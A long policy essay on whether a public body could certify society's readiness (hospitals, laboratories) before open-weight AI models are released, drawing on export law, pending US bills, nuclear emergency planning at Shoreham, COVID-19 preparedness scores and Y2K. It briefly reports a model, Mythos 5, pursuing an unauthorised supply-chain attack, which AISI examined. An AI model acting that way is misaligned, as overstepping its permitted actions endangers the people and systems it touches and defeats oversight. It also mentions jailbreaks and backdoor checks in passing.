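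Section 3(c) of the June order did not prevent Commerce from issuing the directive, because it only limits how officials may interpret that section. Commerce relied on export law, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains how. Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Under a rule on "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

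The weak point was whether someone who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer has received the technology. Under earlier rules they probably have not, because Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service and has said that potential access alone is not a release. The department could reply that users might copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that existing rules do not support this reply, because they exclude a program's compiled form from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, but applied to foreign nationals from every country. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive.

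An order against publishing weights would avoid the main weakness in that theory, because someone who downloads the weights receives the technology itself. According to the essay, that is probably a release. Commerce might therefore have a stronger case for ordering a developer not to give weights to foreigners than it had with Fable 5, whose weights had never left Anthropic's control.

It would have to act before the weights went online, though. Export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated, an exception the essay links to the constitutional protection of free access to information. The Fable case did not settle whether a developer could use the same exception to defend publishing the weights. There is also no standing control on weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that the Biden administration created a category for them in January 2025 but excluded published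 weights from it. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

Governments can still make the weights harder to use after publication. Khawam argues that export controls can work even then, but only at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy points to hosting sites such as Hugging Face and to the cloud companies whose servers most people would need to run a large model. A US ban could cover both, and would probably keep most ordinary businesses from using a prohibited model. It would do less to stop a criminal group that has its own hardware or rents servers abroad, which is why MacCarthy wants cooperation with China. The day after the Fable directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and promoted its access without borders, according to Lawfare.

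The directive is also a poor template for a readiness decision. Commerce gave Anthropic no specific account of its security concern, and the reported reason was a gap in the model's safeguards. Open-weight models have such gaps by design, so the same standard, applied consistently, would rule out every open-weight release of similar capability, however well hospitals or laboratories had prepared. Anthropic thinks government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it asked for a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

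### What Congress might add

Senators were discussing such a power in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, while developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

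A duty of care might let a court consider society's readiness indirectly. If a developer published weights while knowing that most hospitals had not repaired a flaw the model could exploit, a court might find that the developer had not taken reasonable steps. But the court would usually rule after the harm, and the reported terms include nothing about outside defences or open weights. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

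By early December members of Congress had put forward three more detailed proposals that would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards that models must meet, and let the commerce secretary stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model, so of the three it most resembles a certificate in form. Like Schiff's bill, the third proposal, a revised FRONTIER Act, would rely on licensed private verifiers.

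Hashim and colleagues describe all three regimes as evaluating models. They mention no test of whether society can cope with a release, and they do not discuss how the bills treat open weights. Congress could add a readiness test to any of the regimes, and a regulator that can already withhold approval would be a natural choice to run it. Timing is a more immediate problem. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders almost at once, but most of its measures would start 18 months later. If open-weight models still trail closed ones by the lag AISI measured in July, they could by then match hacking abilities that closed models do not yet have.

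The table compares these federal instruments as of early December 2026. Where it says nothing has been reported, the full terms may contain more.

| US federal instrument | Status | Covers open weights? | Assesses outside defences? | Can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Issued | Its text does not exclude them | No; it supports defenders separately | No |
| August framework | Voluntary; unpublished on 10 September | Reportedly exempts them | Nothing reported | No formal power; informal pressure is possible |
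| September accord | Voluntary; six signatories | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | No |
| Export controls | In force; Fable 5 directive lifted on 30 June | Probably, until publication | Not in the reported grounds for the Fable 5 directive | Yes in practice, on contested legal grounds |
| Senate draft | Talks stalled by 29 September | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Yes, subject to court challenge |
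| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals | Not law | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Yes |

An official who wanted to stop a dangerous open-weight release now would probably use export law, but would need to know about the release before the weights were online. The August framework could have provided that warning, but it reportedly excludes open-weight models.

### State laws and other countries

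*Beyond the Binary* describes current governance frameworks as poorly equipped for the risks of open-weight models. Some laws, however, go further than anything in force at the US federal level.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, as an open-weight release does. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. A developer that must publish a safety plan still decides for itself whether to release the model.

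Britain's AISI is a capable testing body, but it has no power to forbid a release. When the government set up AISI in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require some providers of services to the public to pass a security assessment. The measures apply to services, so a company that only posts weights for download may fall outside them. Z.ai's self-imposed delay of GLM-5.3 fits that reading, though a regulator could have been involved without anyone saying so.

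The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to giving a body the authority to certify society's readiness. It exempts many open-source models from paperwork, but not those that pose a "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Developers of these models must test them, and must assess and reduce the risks they could create across the EU. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. For open weights, only restricting availability is much use, and only if the Commission acts before release. The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before they release a model.

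The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists the balance between offence and defence among the sources of risk that developers should consider. A developer that followed the code carefully might well ask whether hospitals could withstand attacks that used its model, but it would answer that question itself, and the Commission has no duty to certify the answer. The Commission also could not protect Europe by restricting a model only there, because published weights reach every country.

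## Has public preparedness ever been certified before a hazardous technology could operate?

Since 1980, US nuclear regulators have made a judgment much like a readiness certificate. Before a new reactor can go beyond low-power tests, they must find that the operator and the surrounding authorities could protect the public in an accident. The judgment covers sirens, buses and hospitals as well as the reactor itself.

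### How emergency plans became a condition of a reactor licence

Until 1979, US states and counties could choose whether to plan for a reactor accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1988), which licenses US reactors, later wrote that regulators had paid little attention to such plans because they thought good engineering and management would make them unnecessary. Then a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In December 1979 President Carter put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of emergency planning outside plant sites, and in June 1980 Congress told the NRC to make an adequate emergency plan a condition of an operating licence.

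The operator plans for the site, while state and local governments normally plan for two zones around it. The first extends about 10 miles and covers people who might breathe in radioactive material or receive radiation directly from the plume. The second extends about 50 miles, where food and water might be contaminated.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Review and Approval of State and Local Radiological Emergency Plans and Preparedness* (1983) sets out the steps by which FEMA approves these plans. Only a state can apply, and it must declare in its application that the plans would adequately protect people in the emergency planning zones. Officials from FEMA and seven other agencies advise the state and criticise its plans, but do not write them. The state, the local governments and the operator then rehearse the plans together, using enough staff to show that they could carry them out.

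Federal observers watch the rehearsal, discuss it with the participants within 48 hours and report any deficiencies in writing. The state may have to repeat the parts that went badly. Before FEMA can approve the plans, there must be a public meeting near the plant where residents can ask questions and suggest changes. A senior official at FEMA headquarters then approves or rejects the plans in writing, and anyone with an interest in the decision has 30 days to appeal. After that, the state and local governments must repeat the full exercise at least every two years.

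Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency plans*, the NRC reviews FEMA's finding about the area around the plant, assesses the operator's own plan and makes the overall judgment, so FEMA's approval alone does not license a plant. In a licensing hearing, FEMA's finding is presumed correct unless someone produces evidence against it. The operator pays FEMA a fee for some findings, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, but it can't choose a more lenient agency.

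FEMA can also withdraw its approval if it decides that a plan no longer protects the public. It first tells the governor and the NRC why, and the state has four months to fix the deficiencies or submit an acceptable plan for fixing them. If the state does neither, FEMA withdraws its approval and announces this in the local press. The NRC separately gives operating reactors four months to correct serious deficiencies in preparedness. If the deficiencies remain, the NRC must promptly decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other enforcement action.

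### What "reasonable assurance" means

The NRC must find "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in an emergency. It judges this against 16 planning standards. These require, for example, that each organisation have assigned duties and enough staff to work around the clock, and that there be a way to warn the public and arrangements to treat contaminated casualties. The operator must also estimate how long an evacuation would take.

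None of the standards sets a limit on how many people may be harmed. In June 1986 the commission's lawyers explained the test to FEMA, which was reviewing plans for the Seabrook reactor on the New Hampshire coast. They said that the rules set no evacuation time, and that a plan need not prevent all harm or cope with the worst conceivable accident (NRC, 1986). They were responding to some people's claim that the authorities must be able to clear or shelter the crowds on nearby beaches in about half an hour.

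Emergency plans must work for a wide range of accidents, including some that release radiation early. The operator must alert the authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, and the authorities must then be able to alert the public within another 15 minutes. Beyond that, the aim is "dose savings", meaning people receive less radiation than they would without the plan. How much less depends on local roads, buildings and weather.

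This is mainly a test of whether a response is organised and workable. Inspectors would check that each of the hypothetical hospitals had a recovery plan, trained staff and recent rehearsals. They would not assess whether fewer than five would be out of action for more than a day, so the hospitals might pass and still suffer a hundred outages of that length. A certifier of open weights could adopt such a test fairly soon, because inspectors can check a rehearsal more easily than they can forecast an attack.

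The NRC once told Congress that there was reasonable assurance at all of the roughly 70 licensed sites. That count leaves out plants that never got a licence, and the agencies had worked with operators and local governments on sites that were hard to evacuate, so it doesn't show that nobody fails. A better reason to doubt the findings is that no US reactor accident since Three Mile Island has forced a large evacuation, so nobody knows how well the exercises predict what would happen in one.

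### Shoreham, where the county refused to plan

The system assumes that local governments want to take part, but at Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island in New York, they did not.

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced the plant in 1965 and expected it to cost at most $75 million. The finished plant cost $5.6 billion, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996). LILCO blamed most of the increase on changing federal safety requirements. Interest and other carrying costs made up about $2 billion of the total.

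Suffolk County, where the plant stood, at first helped with emergency planning and took $150,000 from LILCO for it. The county returned the money in March 1982 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, then spent about $600,000 on planning with its own experts. County legislators held eight days of hearings on the draft plan and travelled to Three Mile Island to meet officials and residents. On 17 February 1983 they rejected the draft and resolved never to adopt another. Suffolk County (1983) argued that no plan could protect residents from a serious accident, and that adopting one would mislead them into thinking they were safe. New York State declined to impose a plan on the county.

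LILCO therefore wrote its own plan, under which its employees would do work normally done by police and public officials. FEMA had never reviewed a plan that no government supported. FEMA's contractor found 34 inadequacies in the first version, even though only 109 of the usual 196 detailed criteria applied. LILCO corrected most of them, but it couldn't correct its lack of legal authority, because a New York court had ruled that a private company could not exercise government functions such as controlling traffic and activating sirens.

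The county also passed a law making it a misdemeanour to play the part of its officials in an exercise. The exercise went ahead anyway on 13 February 1986, with federal staff in those roles. According to *Emergency Planning* (1986), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, bus drivers set out late and did not know their routes. FEMA recorded five deficiencies, each serious enough to have failed an ordinary plan, along with 38 lesser faults.

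FEMA neither passed nor failed the plan, having told the NRC beforehand that it could not make a finding unless the state and county took part. The head of FEMA's regional office nevertheless wrote in a draft report that the agency could not give reasonable assurance of public safety. FEMA's director wanted the sentence removed, saying it was a personal opinion and amounted to a finding. The regional head resigned rather than delete it. An NRC official said the commission could treat the published report as if it were negative. Even so, FEMA's ability to withhold a finding in the hardest case made it a poor certifier.

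### How Shoreham got its licence

The NRC then changed its rules. Its proposal attracted about 11,500 letters, and opponents and supporters sent 27,000 more form letters to Congress and the White House. Under the final rule, which took effect in December 1987, the commission would judge a utility's plan by the same 16 standards as a government's, with allowances for what the utility could not do alone. It could also presume that state and local officials would generally follow the utility's plan in a real emergency, unless someone showed otherwise. The commission argued that Congress had never meant to let local governments block a substantially completed plant by refusing to plan.

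The presumption has some basis, since few officials would fail to respond to a nuclear accident. But officials who have never practised a plan may carry it out badly, and an exercise can't show how they would perform if they refuse to take part.

LILCO held another exercise in June 1988, and on 9 September FEMA reached a positive finding. The FEMA regional office recommended that finding although it still rated seven parts of the plan inadequate, with 94 adequate. According to *Shoreham SER for 25% License* (Varga, 1988), an NRC staff review, FEMA assumed that officials who had refused to plan would do their best, follow LILCO's plan and have enough resources for their part of it. The assumption about resources was hard to reconcile with New York's earlier statement that the state alone did not have the resources to protect the public.

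On 20 April 1989 the commissioners voted 4 to 0 to let Shoreham run at full power. It was the first US plant licensed based on a utility's emergency plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. The licence hardly mattered by then, because LILCO had already agreed with the governor to give up the plant. Under the deal, the state would buy it for $1 and LILCO would get a decade of rate increases.

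Shoreham never sold power commercially. Dismantling it cost about $181.5 million, and the NRC ended the licence in May 1995. Shareholders absorbed $1.4 billion of the construction cost, and customers were to pay the other $4.2 billion over 40 years. The New York State Comptroller calculated that the average household paid an extra $424 in 1994.

Massachusetts also refused to plan for an emergency at the Seabrook reactor, just across the state line, but the reactor still opened. In January 1991 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's decision to let the reactor's licence take effect immediately (Cordes, 1991, *Litigation Report 1991-02*).

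### What a certifier of open weights could borrow from nuclear planning

Joint exercises are worth copying because they can reveal problems that a written plan does not, such as LILCO's drivers not knowing their routes. A certifier could ask a group of hospitals to restore their records from backup while clinicians worked on paper, and watch what went wrong. It could also give a specialist agency's findings about hospitals or laboratories the legal weight that the NRC gives FEMA's, presuming them correct unless someone produced evidence against them.

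Shoreham also shows how a certifier can use an assumption in place of evidence. FEMA assumed that Suffolk County would follow LILCO's plan, but it at least listed its assumptions, so outsiders could see how much depended on them. The certifier of an open-weight model would be tempted to assume likewise that hospitals will install a patch once a vendor supplies it, but even willing hospitals may lack the staff.

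An AI company, like a utility, would probably ask for approval after spending most of the money, and the regulator would feel pressure not to waste it. That pressure should be weaker in AI, because a developer that cannot publish its weights can still sell access to the model, while an idle reactor earns nothing.

The NRC can also license tests at up to 5% of full power without any finding about off-site preparedness. In April 1987, LILCO asked to run Shoreham at 25% while the dispute over its plan continued. NRC staff agreed that this would be less dangerous than running at full power. The reactor would contain about a quarter as much radioactive material, and in most core-melt accidents, doses high enough to threaten injury would reach about one mile from the plant instead of three. Accidents would also develop more slowly, leaving more time to evacuate.

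A developer could do something similar by giving selected defenders access first, or by publishing a smaller model. But even small steps can be hard to reverse. LILCO's tests at 5% power in 1985 contaminated the plant with radioactivity, so it later had to be dismantled as a nuclear facility. Publishing weights is even harder to reverse. A developer that sees a problem after publishing a small model can't withdraw it the way an operator can reduce a reactor from 25% power to zero, and can only decide not to publish a larger one.

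The comparison with reactors starts to fail here. Planners can draw a 10-mile circle around a reactor and count the schools inside, but published weights can be used anywhere. A reactor also has an operator on duty who notices an accident and calls the authorities, whereas the first warning that a criminal is running a downloaded model on a private machine may come from the victim. FEMA's power to withdraw its approval would mean little if a reactor couldn't be shut down, and no one can shut down every downloaded copy of a model.

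Unlike an accident, an attack can also be aimed at the hospitals that did worst in the exercise, so a certifier could not publish the results as freely as FEMA does.

Time is the most practical obstacle. More than six years passed between Suffolk County's refusal and Shoreham's full-power licence, and even a cooperative state repeats its full exercise only every two years. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so a certifier that started work when a developer applied would finish long after an equivalent model was available elsewhere. Hospitals and laboratories would therefore have to rehearse regularly, whether or not a release was pending.

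### Did preparedness scores predict what happened in COVID-19?

Health agencies had scored countries on their readiness for epidemics before COVID-19, so researchers could compare the scores with how countries fared in a real emergency. Nuclear planners have not had an emergency that would allow the same comparison.

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced one of the main scoring systems, the Joint External Evaluation, in 2016. A country volunteers for it and first scores itself. A team of outside experts then visits for about a week and agrees with the country on a score from 1 to 5 for each of roughly 50 indicators, such as whether laboratories can test for important diseases. A score of 1 means no capacity and 5 means capacity that the country can sustain. More than 100 countries had completed an evaluation by the time of the pandemic. The evaluation has no pass mark, and low scores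 do not restrict what a country is allowed to do.

The Global Health Security Index scored countries without requiring them to volunteer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in October 2019, weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19. Their researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, and turned the answers into a score out of 100. The United States ranked first with 83.5, Britain second with 77.9 and New Zealand 35th with 54.

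The United States went on to lose more than a million people to COVID-19, while New Zealand had very few deaths until it had vaccinated most of its population. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, and New Zealand had the advantage of being a remote island. In *Epidemiology & Infection*, Haider and colleagues (2020) compared scores from both systems with deaths across many countries up to 1 July 2020. The two systems agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But countries with higher scores tended to have somewhat more deaths per million people, with a correlation of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO evaluation.

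Preparedness presumably did not cause deaths. Rich countries score well, but they also have older populations, receive more travellers and count their dead more carefully, all of which raise their recorded death tolls. When Haider and colleagues adjusted for other differences between countries, neither score predicted deaths, but the share of the population over 65 did. Each additional percentage point was associated with about 10% more deaths.

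A larger analysis, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), tried to deal with more of this confounding. It estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries and territories up to September 2021, instead of relying on official counts, and adjusted them for age and other conditions that governments could not quickly change. The preparedness scores still had no meaningful association with infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, although this does not prove that trust was the cause.

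Ledesma and colleagues (2023) got a different answer in *BMJ Global Health*. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, which include victims whom official counts missed. After they adjusted for age and national income, countries with higher index scores had fewer excess deaths. But the finding did not hold when they used estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, so it depends on whose estimates are right. Some of the researchers had also worked on the index.

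These studies show that nobody could have safely used either score as a certificate, though they don't show that preparation is useless. People behind the index pointed out that it measured what a country was able to do, not whether its leaders would do it. That is a fair defence of an index, but it would hardly excuse a mistaken readiness certificate. A certificate is a prediction about harm, so it has to account for whether the defences will be used.

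The framework that Gandhi and colleagues tried on Australia is the same kind of instrument and could fail in the same way. A certifier could at least test it for cyberattacks, because criminals attack hospitals every year, whereas pandemics are rare. The certifier could score several hundred hospitals and see whether the high scorers had fewer or shorter outages. Comparing hospitals in one country would avoid some of the problems of comparing nations, which count deaths differently, but criminals may prefer richer hospitals, which may also be the best prepared. For biological attacks, the certifier would have few events to learn from, and COVID-19 would remain the best available reason to doubt the score.

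### Getting ready for the year 2000

Many older computers stored years as two digits, so engineers expected some of them to treat 2000 as 1900 and fail. Statements of readiness served to make organisations prepare faster and to show customers and governments where they might need a backup plan, but nobody could use them to postpone 1 January.

Most organisations judged their own Year 2000 readiness. US federal agencies sent regular progress reports to the White House budget office, and listed companies had to tell investors how their repairs were going. Lawyers often advised companies to say as little as possible, in case a wrong statement led to a lawsuit. In October 1998 Congress responded with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited liability for statements made in good faith. But federal examiners checked banks' work and could take action against those that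 fell behind.

By mid-December 1999, federal agencies reported that 99.9% of their most important systems were ready. The Commerce Department estimated that repairs across the United States cost about $100 billion. When the date came, there were few serious failures. One of the worst was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital laboratory's computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Staff did not discover the error for months.

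The self-reports appeared to be right. It is unclear how much the repairs achieved, because countries such as Italy, which started late, also had few failures. Those countries may have depended less on old software, or benefited from fixes that customers elsewhere had already demanded. The small number of failures at New Year is therefore weak evidence that self-reporting works in general.

Y2K preparation worked under unusually favourable conditions. Engineers knew what the fault was and could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward, and nobody was trying to make the repair fail. Anyone who falsely claimed to be ready would probably be found out on a known date. A hospital preparing for a new open-weight model doesn't know which flaws people will find with it, and may not learn for years that its own report was too optimistic.

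The protection for honest disclosure would also work well for AI releases. A hospital is more likely to admit that it has not installed its patches if nobody can use the admission against it in court. Examiners like those who visited the banks could then check a sample of the answers. A developer could set a deadline by announcing a release date several months ahead, provided defenders got access to the model in the meantime. If the hospitals were still behind as the date approached, the certifier could ask the developer to wait, which was not an option in 1999.

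## Could a government AI evaluation institute be the certifier?

Government AI evaluation institutes know more than other public bodies about what new models can do, so a developer that wanted a readiness certificate would probably go to one of them first. They already do the first step in judging readiness, which is to establish what capability a release makes available. Most of the later steps concern hospitals, laboratories and the people who depend on them, areas where the institutes have little experience.

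### What the British and American institutes do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and several of its leaders used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Developers give it priority access to leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry. In October 2026 AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, in which an intruder reaches a target through software the target relies on. It also released a tool that helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did during a long test.

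The American institute is smaller and less settled. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing about it uses an older name. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

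According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's current duties include unclassified tests of hacking, biological and chemical capabilities, and checks for hidden backdoors in foreign models. CAISI has also assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but only after the company had published the weights, so the result could not affect the release.

In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on particular models, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). CAISI still publishes guidance on methods. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it.

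CAISI also develops tests with a private partner, Scale AI, under a joint research agreement. In October 2026 Scale published the first, DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve a good or a bad purpose (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The government chose the subject, and Scale brought expertise in building tests. Scale tried the questions on about 30 models, which typically got half of them right, while the best got about two-thirds. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. The test appeared 20 months after the partners announced their agreement in February 2025. That is about three times the longest recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking.

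Little of this work deals with societal readiness. AISI's Challenge Fund pays outside researchers, and its chair has said that one aim is "strengthening our society against emerging threats" (Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). NIST has published practices for incident readiness, but they are for organisations that train and test models, not for hospitals that someone might use a model to attack.

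### What CAISI has to spend

CAISI's budget is probably now lower than the $15 million given in *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way. That figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, and combines $10 million that Congress provided for the 2026 fiscal year with about half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It was fair in August, but the loan covered only the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, and fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September. ABC News put the budget at $10 million in November. The actual amount may be lower, because the budget text that Federal Budget IQ quotes allows CAISI "up to" $10 million.

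Members of both parties want to strengthen CAISI. In June, a House committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called CAISI's funding insufficient and offered an amendment to increase it fivefold, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger centre with its own high-security computers.

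| Proposal for CAISI | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| House committee bill, for 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| IFP's minimal version, with basic tests and standards | $26 million |
| The administration's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's version that could do everything in the US AI Action Plan | $84 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |
| Sexton | At least $100 million |
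| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |

These sums are for studying AI, and a certifier of readiness would also have to pay for studying hospitals and laboratories. The closest IFP's plan comes to this is helping with a centre where banks, utilities and others would report AI-enabled attacks and warn one another. With $84 million a year, CAISI could help build the centre and analyse the reports, but with $26 million it would have little involvement.

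The estimates may be low even for testing models. IFP expects a good test to last for many years, which would let staff move from building tests to running them, but two OpenAI models beat AISI's hardest simulated network much sooner than that. IFP also estimates computing at only 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also expects experts to cost more than computing. But AISI warned in July that cheap tests can understate how well a model hacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A certifier that saved money on computing could approve a model without finding out what an attacker could do by running it for longer.

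### What an institute has that other candidates lack

An institute can run the same tests on unreleased models from several developers. A developer cannot do this with its competitors' models, and a health agency would lack the expertise. The institute is therefore well placed to judge a new model's marginal risk by comparing it with what people can already download. AISI's measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones also help show how much time a refusal would gain.

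Developers do not pay the institutes for testing. Private evaluators often depend on AI companies for work, and *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) warns that this gives them a reason to produce favourable results. A public institute can also keep its questions secret for many years, so developers cannot train their models on the answers.

Sexton adds that a government body could use classified information more easily than a private company. This advantage matters most for judging who wants biological weapons. So far, though, CAISI's task is to lead unclassified evaluations, and the June executive order gave the classified hacking tests to the NSA. Khan notes that the security clearances and data-sharing arrangements CAISI would need do not exist in usable form, and thinks setting them up may be harder than gathering the intelligence. Belonging to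 the same government does not guarantee access either. IFP reports that the US cybersecurity agency responsible for critical infrastructure still did not have Mythos weeks after its release.

Developers also grant access to their models voluntarily and can withdraw it. Testing an open-weight model requires more access than conversations with the finished model. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that if users will be able to retrain a model, the people who design the tests need to be able to retrain it too. A Chinese developer has little reason to hand unreleased weights to an American agency whose duties include assessing "adversary" systems.

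Any institute that received such weights would be a valuable target for theft, since a thief could publish the weights without a certificate. In October, AISI described new security measures for its dangerous-capability tests and acknowledged that there was more to do.

### Whom the institute answers to

CAISI's listed duties include serving as industry's "primary point of contact" within the US government, guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries, and ensuring US dominance of international standards. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the centre in 2025, he promised it would check models but said "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The National (2026) reported in June that NIST had dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium and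 added innovation and adoption to the group's goals.

An official with these duties would find it awkward to refuse a certificate to a leading American company. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors, and in 1974 Congress broke it up and gave the regulation to the new NRC. Britain has a milder version of the problem. The government set up AISI inside its technology department, which also wants businesses to use more AI, and AISI's chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

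Political control is a more immediate concern in Washington. In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST has filled in since. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials then told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

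This might bring CAISI more influence and money, as some people think, but it also makes it easier for a political appointee to soften an unwelcome finding, much as FEMA's director tried to do at Shoreham. CAISI has little protection against that because, as the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* notes, it has no basis in statute. A law could give the director a fixed term and require the institute to publish its findings and reasons. Without such protections, outsiders would have trouble telling whether a judgment was technical or political.

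Industry can also influence an institute. Khan argues that a credible evaluator has to hire people from AI companies, because few others have the skills, and should therefore have rules about which cases they may handle and how soon they may return to industry. Research partners can bring conflicts of interest too. Meta, which plans to publish the weights of its next Muse Spark model, bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025. A certifier that used DualChem to judge Meta's model would need someone else to check the test, though the stake doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. Khan would let companies contribute to methods as long as the institute publishes them, has them independently validated and keeps the final say.

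### What happens when the evaluator runs out of time

Khan's commentary discusses a federal law, proposed by OpenAI in June 2026, that would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan's main objection is that such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models, so it weakens as CAISI's workload grows.

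Suppose the law allows 60 days, a thorough evaluation takes one team 30 days, and the institute has two teams, so it can finish four evaluations in time. If seven developers submit models in the same week, three will be released without a finished evaluation. Two more teams would solve the problem, but only until more models arrived or the tests became longer. A developer that expected a bad result could also wait for a busy week to submit its model.

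If the institute misses its deadline and finishes testing after a model is released, the company can still withdraw the model if it runs on the company's own servers, but it can't recall open weights. OpenAI's proposal would leave developers liable for severe harm and make them disclose what CAISI found, but neither measure would get the weights back. Anthropic's framework, proposed eight days later, would let government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests, though with open weights government could only block the release.

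Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. This would suit open weights, because a few more weeks of waiting would usually do less harm than a mistaken release. The time limit is needed because an institute that was short of staff or under political pressure could otherwise block a model by never finishing its evaluation.

### Should the review be compulsory, and how much of it public?

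Sexton wants Congress to make review compulsory, partly because developers can leave a voluntary scheme and partly because officials have been improvising. The Fable 5 directive followed another company's report of a jailbreak, not a systematic evaluation. According to Sexton, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but the administration responded to it very differently, which allowed people to suspect that it was punishing Anthropic. A compulsory process that applied the same tests to every developer would at least make unequal treatment easier to see.

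The comparison with other industries is weaker. Sexton lists cars among the products that the United States vets before they reach the public, but American carmakers certify their own compliance with safety standards, and regulators rely on later tests and recalls. That system would not work for open weights, which nobody can recall, so the case for checking them in advance is stronger than it is for cars.

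Sexton acknowledges drawbacks to giving CAISI the decision. Developers release models every few months, while agencies can take years to act, and a president could use the power for reasons unrelated to safety. The memo's alternative is licensed private auditors paid by the developers. Sexton prefers either arrangement to the present one. But both would assess whether the model is safe to release, which an institute could do thoroughly without finding out whether any hospital had installed a patch.

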